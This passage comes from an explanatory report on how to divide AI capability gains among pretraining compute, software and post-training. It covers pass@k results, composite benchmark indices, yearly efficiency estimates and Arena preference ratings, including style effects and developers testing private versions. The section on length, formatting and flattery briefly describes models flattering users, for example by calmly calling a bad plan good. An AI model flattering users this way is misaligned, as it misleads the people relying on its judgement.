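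The model's behaviour on individual positions helps explain why pass@16 stayed flat. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move with a probability below 5 percent into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely.

These percentages don't necessarily apply to commercial models. Even the researchers' extrapolation stops at 10²¹ FLOP, about a ten-thousandth of the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They found a similar relation between pretraining and later gains in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, but they reported only pass@1 for it, so the evidence for the contrast between one attempt and sixteen comes only from chess.

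### Does post-training only elicit what was there?

Many researchers take the results at large k to mean that post-training only elicits, or brings out, abilities that pretraining supplied. As an argument about credit, this has three premises:

1. The base model already had the ability, since it can produce correct answers if it gets enough attempts.
2. Credit for an ability belongs to the stage of training that put it there.
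3. Making a model use an ability reliably doesn't give it a new capability.

If all three hold, pretraining should get nearly all the credit for capability, however much post-training raises scores on the first attempt.

The first premise has a lot of support in mathematics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found something similar for factual questions. The trained model's lead over the base model narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256, which suggests that reinforcement learning made facts easier to recall and added few new ones.

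But whether an ability is "already present" depends on how many attempts count. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large number of attempts, even random tokens would form a correct solution. The premise therefore needs a practical limit on attempts, and with a limit of 128 it is false for Sun and colleagues' puzzles. A defender could say that the model already had the separate skills, but this is a weaker claim because post-training would still have to combine them.

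The second premise is wrong because the base model's ability can be necessary without deserving all the credit. A user who gets only one answer needs both that ability and the training that brings it out. If having an ability first were enough to earn the credit, the credit for pretraining would belong to the people who wrote the training text.

A better argument for favouring pretraining is that post-training may be easier to replace. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) matched the first-answer accuracy of reinforcement learning on several tests without further training, by repeatedly resampling parts of the base model's answer. If several methods that need little compute can bring out the same ability, the base model is the input that is hard to replace. However, resampling uses extra compute to answer every question, so it replaces post-training with another input.

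The third premise is partly a matter of definition. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, calls pass@1 "reliability" and pass@k "capability, or coverage". Researchers can use the words this way, but doing so determines in advance how credit is assigned. In ordinary speech, we wouldn't call a doctor capable of diagnosing a disease if she got the diagnosis right once in 20 tries. A model also needs reliability to complete long tasks, which require many correct steps in a row.

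The elicitation view is older than reasoning models. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a large Llama model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and it answered a wide range of requests well. They proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it which style to answer in. Their claim was about instruction tuning, and they made it before developers used reinforcement learning on the present scale.

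Yue and colleagues extended the view to reinforcement learning in 2025, but only for the methods in use at the time, and they hoped that better exploration and interaction with an environment would go further. *Reasoning with Sampling* and *Beyond Reasoning* broadly support them, while Wen and colleagues, Sun and colleagues and *KARL* disagree. Qu and Shen and colleagues hold that each side is right for some tasks, and *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also found a modest gain in reasoning after 2,000 further training steps. This mixed position fits the evidence best. Pretraining probably deserves most of the credit for which mathematics problems a model can solve at all, but the puzzle results show that reinforcement learning sometimes adds something.

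### Which k matters to which user

The right measure for someone who can't check answers is pass@1. A hundred answers to a legal question are little use to someone who can't tell which is right. Taking the most common answer can help, but only if the correct answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one. For this user, most of the credit in the invented example goes to post-training.

A programmer with a thorough set of tests, or a mathematician with software that verifies proofs, can make many attempts and keep one that passes. The right k is the number of attempts the user can run. In the example, the post-trained model is the better choice for up to 17 attempts and the base model for 18 or more. A user with access to both could try the post-trained model first, then use the base model on any problems it doesn't solve.

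Large values of k are useful only if the checker is accurate. Suppose the user accepts the first answer that passes, and the checker passes every correct answer but also 1 percent of wrong ones. With up to 100 attempts, the share of problems for which the base model's accepted answer is correct falls from 99 percent to about 84 percent. If the checker passes 5 percent of wrong answers, the share falls to about 51 percent, below the post-trained model's 60 percent.

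## Composite capability indices

Single benchmarks saturate quickly, so analysts who want a longer record combine many of them into a composite index. Several recent estimates of software progress use such an index. Most of them are higher than the estimates from pretraining loss, but the different measure is only one possible reason.

The simplest index is an average. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, averaged scores on ten benchmarks in the 2025 version of its Intelligence Index. An average compares models fairly only if they were all tested on the same benchmarks, and models released years apart rarely were.

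The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with missing results by estimating how hard each benchmark is at the same time as how capable each model is:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Models tested on two benchmarks link those benchmarks, so a 2021 model and a 2025 model can share a scale without having a test in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, introduced the method. It used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to find the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once.

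A benchmark's steepness, α, determines how well it separates similar models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with α = 0.21, and about 35 more to do so on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks with α = 0.08.

The scores alone don't determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Adding 10 to every C and D leaves every predicted score unchanged, as does doubling every C and D while halving every α. *Rosetta Stone* therefore sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, to 0 and its steepness to 1. The current ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These choices don't affect attribution, because they shift or stretch the whole scale evenly.

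The shape of σ is a more serious assumption, because it fixes the distances between models. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But *Rosetta Stone* reports that a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent fits the scores about as well as the S-curve, so the data give little reason to prefer one set of distances to the other. Epoch AI also refits the whole index as new results arrive, so an old model's score can change without the model being retested.

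### From an index to a yearly rate

To get software progress from the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the software. The main estimate takes three steps:

1. Estimate k from families of models that one developer trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Three generations of Meta's LLaMA models gave an average of 0.168.
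2. Subtract k × ln F from the capability of each frontier model. The remainder, b, rose by 0.297 a year.
3. Calculate e^(0.297/0.168), which is about 6. The compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, so software accounts for a little over half of the gain, although the software and frontier figures come from slightly different sets of models. Because the equation is linear in ln F, shares of index points are also shares of the growth in effective compute. This removes one source of disagreement, provided the relationship is in fact linear.

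The estimate is very sensitive to k, and each family has only four models.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

If extra compute improved LLaMA 3.1 only a little, software must have contributed more to the other models. The researchers are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it.

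They also tried two quite different methods. An ordinary regression, which estimates the effects of compute and release date together, gave 20-fold a year, with an interval from 7 to 40. Newer models usually have both more compute and better software, so the regression cannot separate their effects reliably. The other method tracks the least compute anyone has used to reach a narrow band of capability. The median over ten bands was about 10-fold a year, but individual bands ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold.

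Aaron Scher applied this second approach to the Artificial Analysis index, using models from 2023 to 2025, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025). Scher fitted one line for each level of the index. The median line implies a 16-fold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level, and a weighted mean of the lines gives about 60-fold. The weighted mean drops to about 25-fold if one level, whose line implies a 30,000-fold yearly fall, is excluded. Scher expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

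Pairs of models released close together can badly distort this kind of estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold efficiency gain in a month, or a gain of about 240 million times (5¹²) in a year. That rate is implausible, and Grok 4 was probably an inefficient model for its date.

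### Why the yearly rates differ

| Estimate | Measure | Yearly fall in compute needed | Reported range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining loss | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *Rosetta Stone*, k from model families | ECI method | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| *Rosetta Stone*, k from all models | ECI method | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| *Rosetta Stone*, regression on compute and date | ECI method | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
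| *Rosetta Stone*, least compute in each band | ECI method | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI, median level | Artificial Analysis index | 16-fold | not given |
| MIRI, weighted mean | Artificial Analysis index | about 60-fold | not given |

Some of the ranges are confidence intervals, and others show the spread between model families or capability bands. The estimate from time horizons, about 3.5-fold, is close to the estimate from loss.

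Statistical method can explain the whole gap between the loss estimate and the main index estimate. *Rosetta Stone* gives figures from 2.7-fold to 20-fold with the same index, depending on the method. The lowest comes from fitting one line through all models to estimate k. The researchers think this overstates the return to compute, because some of the rise along that line comes from better software in the newer, larger models.

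Distillation made little difference in the *Rosetta Stone* analysis, where adding distilled models to the sample changed the main estimate from 6-fold to 5-fold. It could matter more for Scher's question of how little compute developers need to repeat a result that someone else has already achieved. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute.

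The **period** covered probably matters a good deal. The loss data end in 2023, before developers trained reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought a roughly 10-fold efficiency gain on tests such as GPQA and MATH. Spread over two years, a 10-fold gain is a factor of 3.2 a year, which would raise a 5-fold annual rate to Scher's 16-fold. The close match is not reliable evidence, because these tests cover science and mathematics, where reasoning helps most, but the calculation shows that a change of period could produce a gap of this size.

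The choice of models has a smaller effect. The rate rose from 6-fold to 9-fold when *Rosetta Stone* tracked the models with the best software for their compute instead of the most capable ones.

The closest to a like-for-like comparison is between the two indices, where similar methods gave medians of 10-fold and 16-fold, but for different models. None of these estimates applies one method to the same models using both loss and an index, as a proper test of the two measures would. The measure probably has some effect, because post-training raises scores on many benchmarks and barely improves loss. But the published rates don't show how large that effect is, so they aren't good evidence that moving from loss to benchmarks doubles the credit due to software.

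### Developers with different software

The loss-based estimate assumes that all developers have equally good software at a given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that if software quality correlates with compute, comparisons between developers misstate the return to compute. The same objection applies to estimates based on a capability index.

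Suppose the index rises by 0.5 units a year, compute grows fourfold a year, and the true k is 0.15. Software progress is then e^(0.5/0.15) ÷ 4, or about 7-fold a year. An analyst who doesn't know k tries to estimate it by comparing developers within one year:

| Software of a developer with ten times the compute | Estimated k | Estimated software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as efficient | 0.195 | 3-fold |
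| Equally efficient | 0.15 | 7-fold |
| Half as efficient | 0.105 | 29-fold |

If larger developers also have better software, the analyst credits compute with gains that came from the software. If their software is worse, it hides part of what compute achieved. Both are plausible, because the richest laboratories can afford the best researchers, but a developer short of chips has more reason to use them efficiently.

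Estimating k within one family avoids most of this, because the developer used the same recipe for every model in it. But this k comes from twelve Meta models, so it may not describe the return to compute at OpenAI or DeepSeek.

### Where post-training goes

None of these estimates isolates post-training. Most of the recent models in both indices are finished products, so their scores include the benefits of post-training. Most post-training compute is unpublished and therefore missing from F, so any gains from post-training are counted in b, together with those from better architectures, better data and the reasoning a model does before it answers.

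Omitted post-training compute can be mistaken for software progress. If post-training grew from almost nothing to half of all training compute, leaving it out would understate the newer models' compute by a factor of 2 and overstate the software gain by the same factor. This error is modest compared with the ranges above. A larger problem is that b is a single number that combines post-training with other software gains. Separating them would require index scores for base models and their post-trained versions, along with the compute used in post-training.

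### Did progress speed up with reasoning models?

A change in the trend might also reveal post-training's contribution. If progress sped up when developers began to train reasoning models, some of the speedup could be credited to that training.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. *Rosetta Stone* finds nearly the same, but its detection method also found an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none. The April date is also odd if reasoning models caused the speedup, since OpenAI didn't release its first ones until September 2024. One possible reason for the early date is that the fitted line can bend but not jump, so if scores jumped in the autumn, the line would have to bend earlier to reach them.

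Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more careful test that compares eight kinds of curve on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML. Each curve was fitted to earlier results and then tested on how well it predicted later ones, mainly those from the following six months.

On the first three measures, progress had clearly sped up. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

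WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch AI suggests that the test is unlike anything developers have recently trained for, since a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change.

Even where the acceleration is clear, it can't be attributed to post-training alone, because developers expanded reinforcement learning, had models write out their reasoning and used more compute on each answer within the same few months. The three measures that show acceleration also mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

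### Whether newer benchmarks tilt the index

Another explanation is that the tests changed more than the models did. Benchmark designers want tests that distinguish between current models, and many of the benchmarks added since 2024 require mathematics, coding or several steps of reasoning. Adding many such tests to an index gives more weight to the skills that reasoning models have.

Suppose an index is a weighted average of knowledge and reasoning scores, and that models steadily gain 5 points a year in knowledge and 15 in reasoning. When reasoning has 20 percent of the weight, the index rises by 7 points a year. If new benchmarks raise that weight to 80 percent, the index rises by 13 points a year. The index now grows 86 percent faster, although neither skill is improving faster. If reasoning models were released around the time the weights changed, an analyst would probably credit them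 with the faster growth.

The real index has no explicit weights of this kind, but steep benchmarks have more influence on the distances between similar models. The ECI benchmarks released since 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. This is consistent with the tilt explanation, but it could also be because designers became better at writing tests that separate models.

The WeirdML result also fits this explanation. WeirdML is a single benchmark with a fixed character, so what it measures has less room to shift, and it showed no acceleration. But METR's results, which come from a common task suite, and the mathematics index, which covers one subject, both showed acceleration. A shift from knowledge tests to reasoning tests can't fully explain either case. A smaller shift could still occur within each, because METR's suite combines short, simple tasks with long ones,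 and the mathematics index combines older problems with newer, harder ones.

Two checks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* don't rule out a tilt, because neither was designed to find one. In the first, the researchers dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, and the yearly gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95 percent of cases. Random subsets keep roughly the same mix of old and new tests, so any tilt would remain. In the second, they compared benchmarks that large developers report in their own publicity or papers with benchmarks that they don't. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on the first group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is decent evidence against large-scale gaming of particular tests, but both groups contained only benchmarks from 2024 or later, and a tilt would affect both.

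The tilt probably makes the ECI's acceleration look larger than it would with a constant mix of tests, but it is unlikely to explain all of the acceleration. The size of the effect will remain unknown until someone tests old and new models on a fixed, broader set of tasks, including ones that are hard to check automatically.

The choice of subjects also affects which model ranks higher. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the ECI and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable led 167 to 164, while Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics. An index with more programming benchmarks could put Fable ahead overall and so reverse any conclusion about which developer's methods had achieved more.

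### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-4.5 answers without reasoning first, while the version of GPT-5 in the index reasons at high effort. Epoch AI, an outside group, estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

| | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 (high effort) |
|---|---|---|
| *Rosetta Stone* capability | 2.09 | 2.65 |
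| ECI | 137.2 (131.4 to 139.3) | 150 (fixed by definition) |

The gap of 0.56 units is about a year of progress at the frontier's usual pace. If Epoch AI is right about compute, none of the gap can be credited to a larger training run, and software in the broad sense accounts for slightly more than all of it, since it also had to make up for the reduction in compute. This conclusion depends only on which of the two models scores higher.

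Converting the gap into compute requires more assumptions. With the average k of 0.168, GPT-4.5 would have needed about 28 times its training compute (e^(0.56/0.168)) to match GPT-5. The multiple is 16 with the k from LLaMA 2 and 106 with the k from LLaMA 3.1. For any given k, the full software gain is larger than the multiple, because GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. But Meta's older models may be a poor guide to how much GPT-4.5 would have improved with another 28-fold increase in compute.

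Not all of the gain can be credited to post-training, because GPT-5 also reasoned before it answered and may have had better pretraining data. A score for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning would help to separate out the effect of reasoning. GPT-4.5's training compute may also have contributed indirectly. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3, an earlier reasoning model, from GPT-4.5. If OpenAI also partly distilled GPT-5 from GPT-4.5, some of the credit belongs to GPT-4.5's large training run.

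Ranking the two models by pretraining loss might well reverse their order, because the larger model with more pretraining would normally predict text better. GPT-4.5 would then be ahead, and the obvious explanation would be compute.

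## Human preference ratings

The measures discussed so far need a known right answer. Preference ratings, which come from people's votes between pairs of answers, also cover requests without one, such as writing a polite email or giving holiday advice. They give post-training more credit than almost any other measure does. Much of that credit is deserved, because a model that doesn't answer requests is little use to most people, but some of it is for answers that are merely longer and more neatly formatted.

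### From votes to ratings

The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each AI model a positive strength π and assumes that

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

A model three times as strong as its opponent should win three votes out of four. Analysts choose the strengths that best fit all the votes. Two models' ratings can be compared even if voters never compared them directly, as long as votes involving other models connect them.

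The Elo scale, borrowed from chess, turns strength into a logarithm: R = 400 × log₁₀ π, plus a constant. The formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means odds of 1.78 to 1, or a win rate of 64 percent. The win rate rises to 76 percent with a lead of 200 points and 91 percent with a lead of 400. Only the gaps between ratings matter, because adding the same number to every rating leaves the win rates unchanged.

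Each rating point represents the same proportional change in the odds of winning, but the difference in usefulness can vary. A 100-point lead could mean that one model is clearly better on 28 percent of requests and no different on the rest, or slightly better on all of them.

The best-known ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023. A visitor writes a request, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of the answers, a tie, or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote.

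Comparing models from different years relies on long chains of shared opponents. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that 205 of the 243 public models they examined had almost stopped appearing in votes. The share of requests in languages other than English also rose from 23.9 percent in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025. An old model's rating therefore reflects the requests people made when it was being rated, and may not show how well it would handle current ones.

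Voters' standards change too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all comparing models that did not change over that period. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. Choices between the two answers were more stable, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend.

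Relative and absolute judgements give very different pictures of progress. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would score about 78 percent against one from May 2023, a rating gain of about 220 points. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site rose from 19.4 to 20.6 percent. An analyst who uses ratings therefore has about 220 points to divide among compute, algorithms and post-training, but would find no gain to divide if they used satisfaction instead.

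### InstructGPT and a model 135 times larger

InstructGPT made preference ratings central to the case for post-training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) post-trained OpenAI's GPT-3 at three sizes. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the models' answers, mostly to requests from OpenAI customers. The contractors then compared the finished models on requests from other customers. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent of the requests in the dataset.

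Contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, a gap of about 300 Elo points. When GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions, InstructGPT's share fell to 71 percent, a gap of about 155 points. Adding the examples therefore closed about half of the gap without any training.

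Public benchmarks gave a different picture. The scores below are for prompts without worked examples, except on TruthfulQA, where the prompt included a few.

| Test | GPT-3, 1.3B | InstructGPT, 1.3B | GPT-3, 175B | InstructGPT, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 54.9 | 55.2 | 78.1 | 80.7 |
| SQuAD v2 (reading) | 52.0 | 45.5 | 64.3 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 17.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 15.2 |
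| French-to-English translation | 30.7 | 25.8 | 38.9 | 34.3 |
| TruthfulQA (truthful and informative answers) | 19.3 | 28.5 | 25.1 | 68.9 |

On the first four tests, the large GPT-3 beat the small InstructGPT by 13 to 23 points. On DROP, the smallest GPT-3 beat the largest InstructGPT, the reverse of the human preference result. With worked examples in the prompt, the largest InstructGPT's DROP score rose to 33.3, close to the 35.3 of the GPT-3 model of the same size. Post-training had therefore probably changed how the model responded to questions without examples more than it had damaged its ability to read. The small InstructGPT clearly beat the large GPT-3 on only one of these tests, TruthfulQA.

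The size ratio of 135 is not a compute-equivalent gain, because the larger model used 135 times as much training compute only if both models trained on the same amount of text. If the amount of text had grown in proportion to model size, the factor would be about 18,000. The 175-billion-parameter model also lost to the small InstructGPT, so a base model would need more than 175 billion parameters to match it. Davidson and colleagues' estimate for instruction following, a gain of more than 3,900, is also a lower bound.

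By Ouyang and colleagues' figures, post-training the largest model took 1.6 percent as much compute as pretraining it, which is more than the 0.3 percent mentioned earlier but still small. They concluded that post-training was a better use of compute than training a larger model, at least for the kinds of request OpenAI's customers were making.

### Why votes favour post-training

Post-training on human preferences optimises almost exactly what the ratings measure. OpenAI first trained a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, to predict the contractors' choices:

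P(a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with r as the natural logarithm of an answer's strength. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train InstructGPT to write answers with high r. In effect, this trained the model to win the kind of comparison OpenAI later used to test it. Pretraining compute improves results in these comparisons only indirectly, because pretraining teaches the model to predict web text.

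Contractors who had produced none of InstructGPT's training data preferred it at about the same rate as the 40 who had, so the model had not simply learned those 40 people's tastes. But this result doesn't show that the answers helped customers finish their work, because both groups came from the same suppliers and made the same kind of judgement.

Base models are also at a more basic disadvantage because they often don't answer. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote a story. Suppose a base model answers only 30 percent of requests, but its answers are as good as the post-trained model's. The post-trained model would win the other 70 percent of comparisons and half of that 30 percent, for a total of 85 percent. InstructGPT's actual win rate was also 85 percent, so we can't tell from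 the rating alone whether post-training improved the answers or just made the model give them.

Either change is useful to ordinary users. But when a post-trained model is compared with a raw base model, much of the credit it gets may be for a skill that almost any post-training would teach. Comparing two post-trained models is a better test of whether votes reward usefulness.

### Length, formatting and flattery

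Arena voters are reasonably good judges. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that describes the platform, experts judged 160 comparisons that voters had also judged. The experts agreed with the voters 73 to 83 percent of the time and with each other 79 to 90 percent of the time. The paper attributes most of the difference to voters making mistakes or missing factual errors. Surge AI, which sells human evaluation and so has a commercial interest in finding fault with free votes, disagreed with 52 percent of the 500 Arena votes it checked. The gap between the two results suggests that its reviewers used different standards or an unusual sample.

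Voters also like long answers with a lot of formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that then ran the Arena, estimated the effect by adding style terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

Here β is a model's strength on a logarithmic scale, and z lists the differences between the two answers in length, headers, lists and bold text. Each difference is divided by the total for both answers, so 20 extra tokens count more in short answers than in long ones. The coefficients γ measure how much each feature affects the vote.

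Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. A length difference one standard deviation above the average added about 43 Elo points, enough to raise a 50 percent win rate to 56 percent. This effect seems too small to explain much of InstructGPT's 300-point lead, but it can easily change the ranking of models with similar scores.

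After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A version of ChatGPT-4o stayed first. On difficult requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to joint first.

There is less evidence on flattery. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and emotional tone to the Arena's style terms because recent models seemed more expressive than older ones. But a model can flatter users without a cheerful tone, for example by calmly telling them that a bad plan is good, and none of these terms would detect that.

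### Private tests and training for the Arena

Developers can also improve a rating by choosing which model to publish. A developer who tests many versions and releases the one with the highest score benefits partly from luck. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Their simulation suggests that the benefit is large, but their paper is inconsistent about the size, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer with models on the platform.

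LMArena's operators disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They pointed out that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions differ, an amount the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. They also said any developer may test private versions, under a policy they had published in March 2024.

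Luck alone would produce a gain of about 11 points if each rating had a standard error of 5 points, since the highest of 50 random draws is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean. New votes remove this error, but they don't remove real differences in how much voters like each version. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of one Cohere model, and these scored 1,097 and 1,059 with nine other models between them, although the margins of error overlapped. Private testing finds the version that voters like most. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good, which is true if the voters' favorite is also the most useful version.

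Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on Arena data helps. They fine-tuned one base model three times for the same number of steps, varying only the share of the data that came from the Arena. Another language model then judged each version's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena requests.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
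|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9 |

The Elo score rises by about 200 points from the first row to the last, with the same base model and the same amount of post-training. The researchers call this overfitting because MMLU did not improve. But MMLU mainly tests knowledge, and post-training adds little of that, so some of the gain could be real skill at the requests people make.

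LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show a gain on the Arena itself. The researchers had already noted that ArenaHard rankings correlate closely with the Arena's. This correlation is good evidence about models in general, but it may not hold for models trained on Arena data. *Style Outweighs Substance* also found that the preferences of language-model judges don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

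### Ratings compared with task success

The most direct recent evidence comes from *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which ten AI agents each post-trained the same 30-billion-parameter Nvidia base model, so pretraining was the same for every model. People then compared the resulting models in blind votes. The researchers also ran 20 benchmarks and included Nvidia's own post-trained version for reference.

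Overall benchmark progress and human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73, but the correlation varied widely between benchmarks. It was 0.95 for WildBench, a chat benchmark graded by a language model. Scores on competition mathematics did not correlate with the ratings, and the model with the best score on AIME 2026 came eighth out of ten in the votes. Voters chose the longer answer in 72 percent of decisive votes.

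In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten models gained on Nvidia's version even after adjustment for style, and the median gain was 28 points. Benchmark scores barely changed, and the changes in ratings and benchmarks were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.19. An analyst using human preference would therefore credit the extra post-training with a clear gain, while one using benchmark accuracy would credit it with almost none.

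One model's median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens, and its style-adjusted rating rose from 207 points below Nvidia's version to 35 below. The longer answers may well have been more useful, since 61 tokens is only a few sentences. The adjustment may also have removed too little of the effect of length. The benchmarks can't settle this, because they don't cover everything people ask for.

Human votes seem to agree better with fact-checking on research tasks. *DR-Arena* (2026), an automated test that checks research agents' answers against the live web, ranked six models in the same order as human voters except for one swapped pair. Six models are too few to show that the agreement holds generally. Graded professional work would be a stronger test of usefulness than either votes or benchmarks.

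### Attribution after adjusting for style

None of these studies divides a rating gain among compute, algorithms and post-training, with or without adjusting for style. *RSI Arena* comes closest. In the first stage, Nvidia's version led the best agent-trained model by 21 points, 1,182 to 1,161. When the ratings were adjusted for style, the two scored 1,094 and 1,095. Style can therefore account for the whole measured gap between these two kinds of post-training. The votes didn't include the base model, so they can't be used to measure how much style contributes to post-training's lead over a base model.

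In the Arena's 2024 rankings, GPT-4o mini, Grok-2 mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash all fell after the adjustment for style. All three are smaller, cheaper members of their families. If larger models generally gain from this adjustment, compute would get more credit under the adjusted rankings. This is weak evidence about compute, because the developers didn't publish how much they used to train these models.

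A proper estimate could replace each model's separate strength in the LMSYS regression with an equation for its rating:

R = constant + a × log₁₀ C + b × T + p × N

C is pretraining compute and T is the release date, which stands in for better algorithms and data. N is 1 for a post-trained model and 0 for a base model. The analyst would fit the regression with and without style terms and compare the values of a and p. As in the earlier example of two tests, the compute-equivalent gain of post-training is 10^(p/a). The figures in this table are invented.

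| | Without style terms | With style terms |
|---|---|---|
| Points per tenfold compute (a) | 60 | 50 |
| Points from post-training (p) | 240 | 150 |
| Compute-equivalent gain of post-training | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Post-training's share when compute also grows tenfold | 80% | 75% |

Here the adjustment cuts the compute-equivalent gain by a factor of ten but barely changes the percentage share, so a study that reported only the share would miss most of the effect.

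The data would have to include base models of several sizes, each with its post-trained version and known training compute. The base models would also need a good prompt and a rule for when to stop. The base model in *RSI Arena* never learned to end its answers, so without a stopping rule p would mostly measure the ability to stop. Adding the term p₂ × N × log₁₀ C would show whether post-training adds more to larger models.

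Even with ideal data, the style-adjusted p might give post-training too little credit. Post-training often makes answers longer, and some of the extra length is useful, such as the steps in a calculation. The regression would count the benefit of those steps as style. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and proposes randomised trials. Researchers could, for example, ask people to choose between versions of one answer that have the same content but different lengths and formatting. This would measure how much votes depend on presentation alone, and the resulting coefficients could replace the ones estimated from ordinary votes.

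## The length of task an agent can complete

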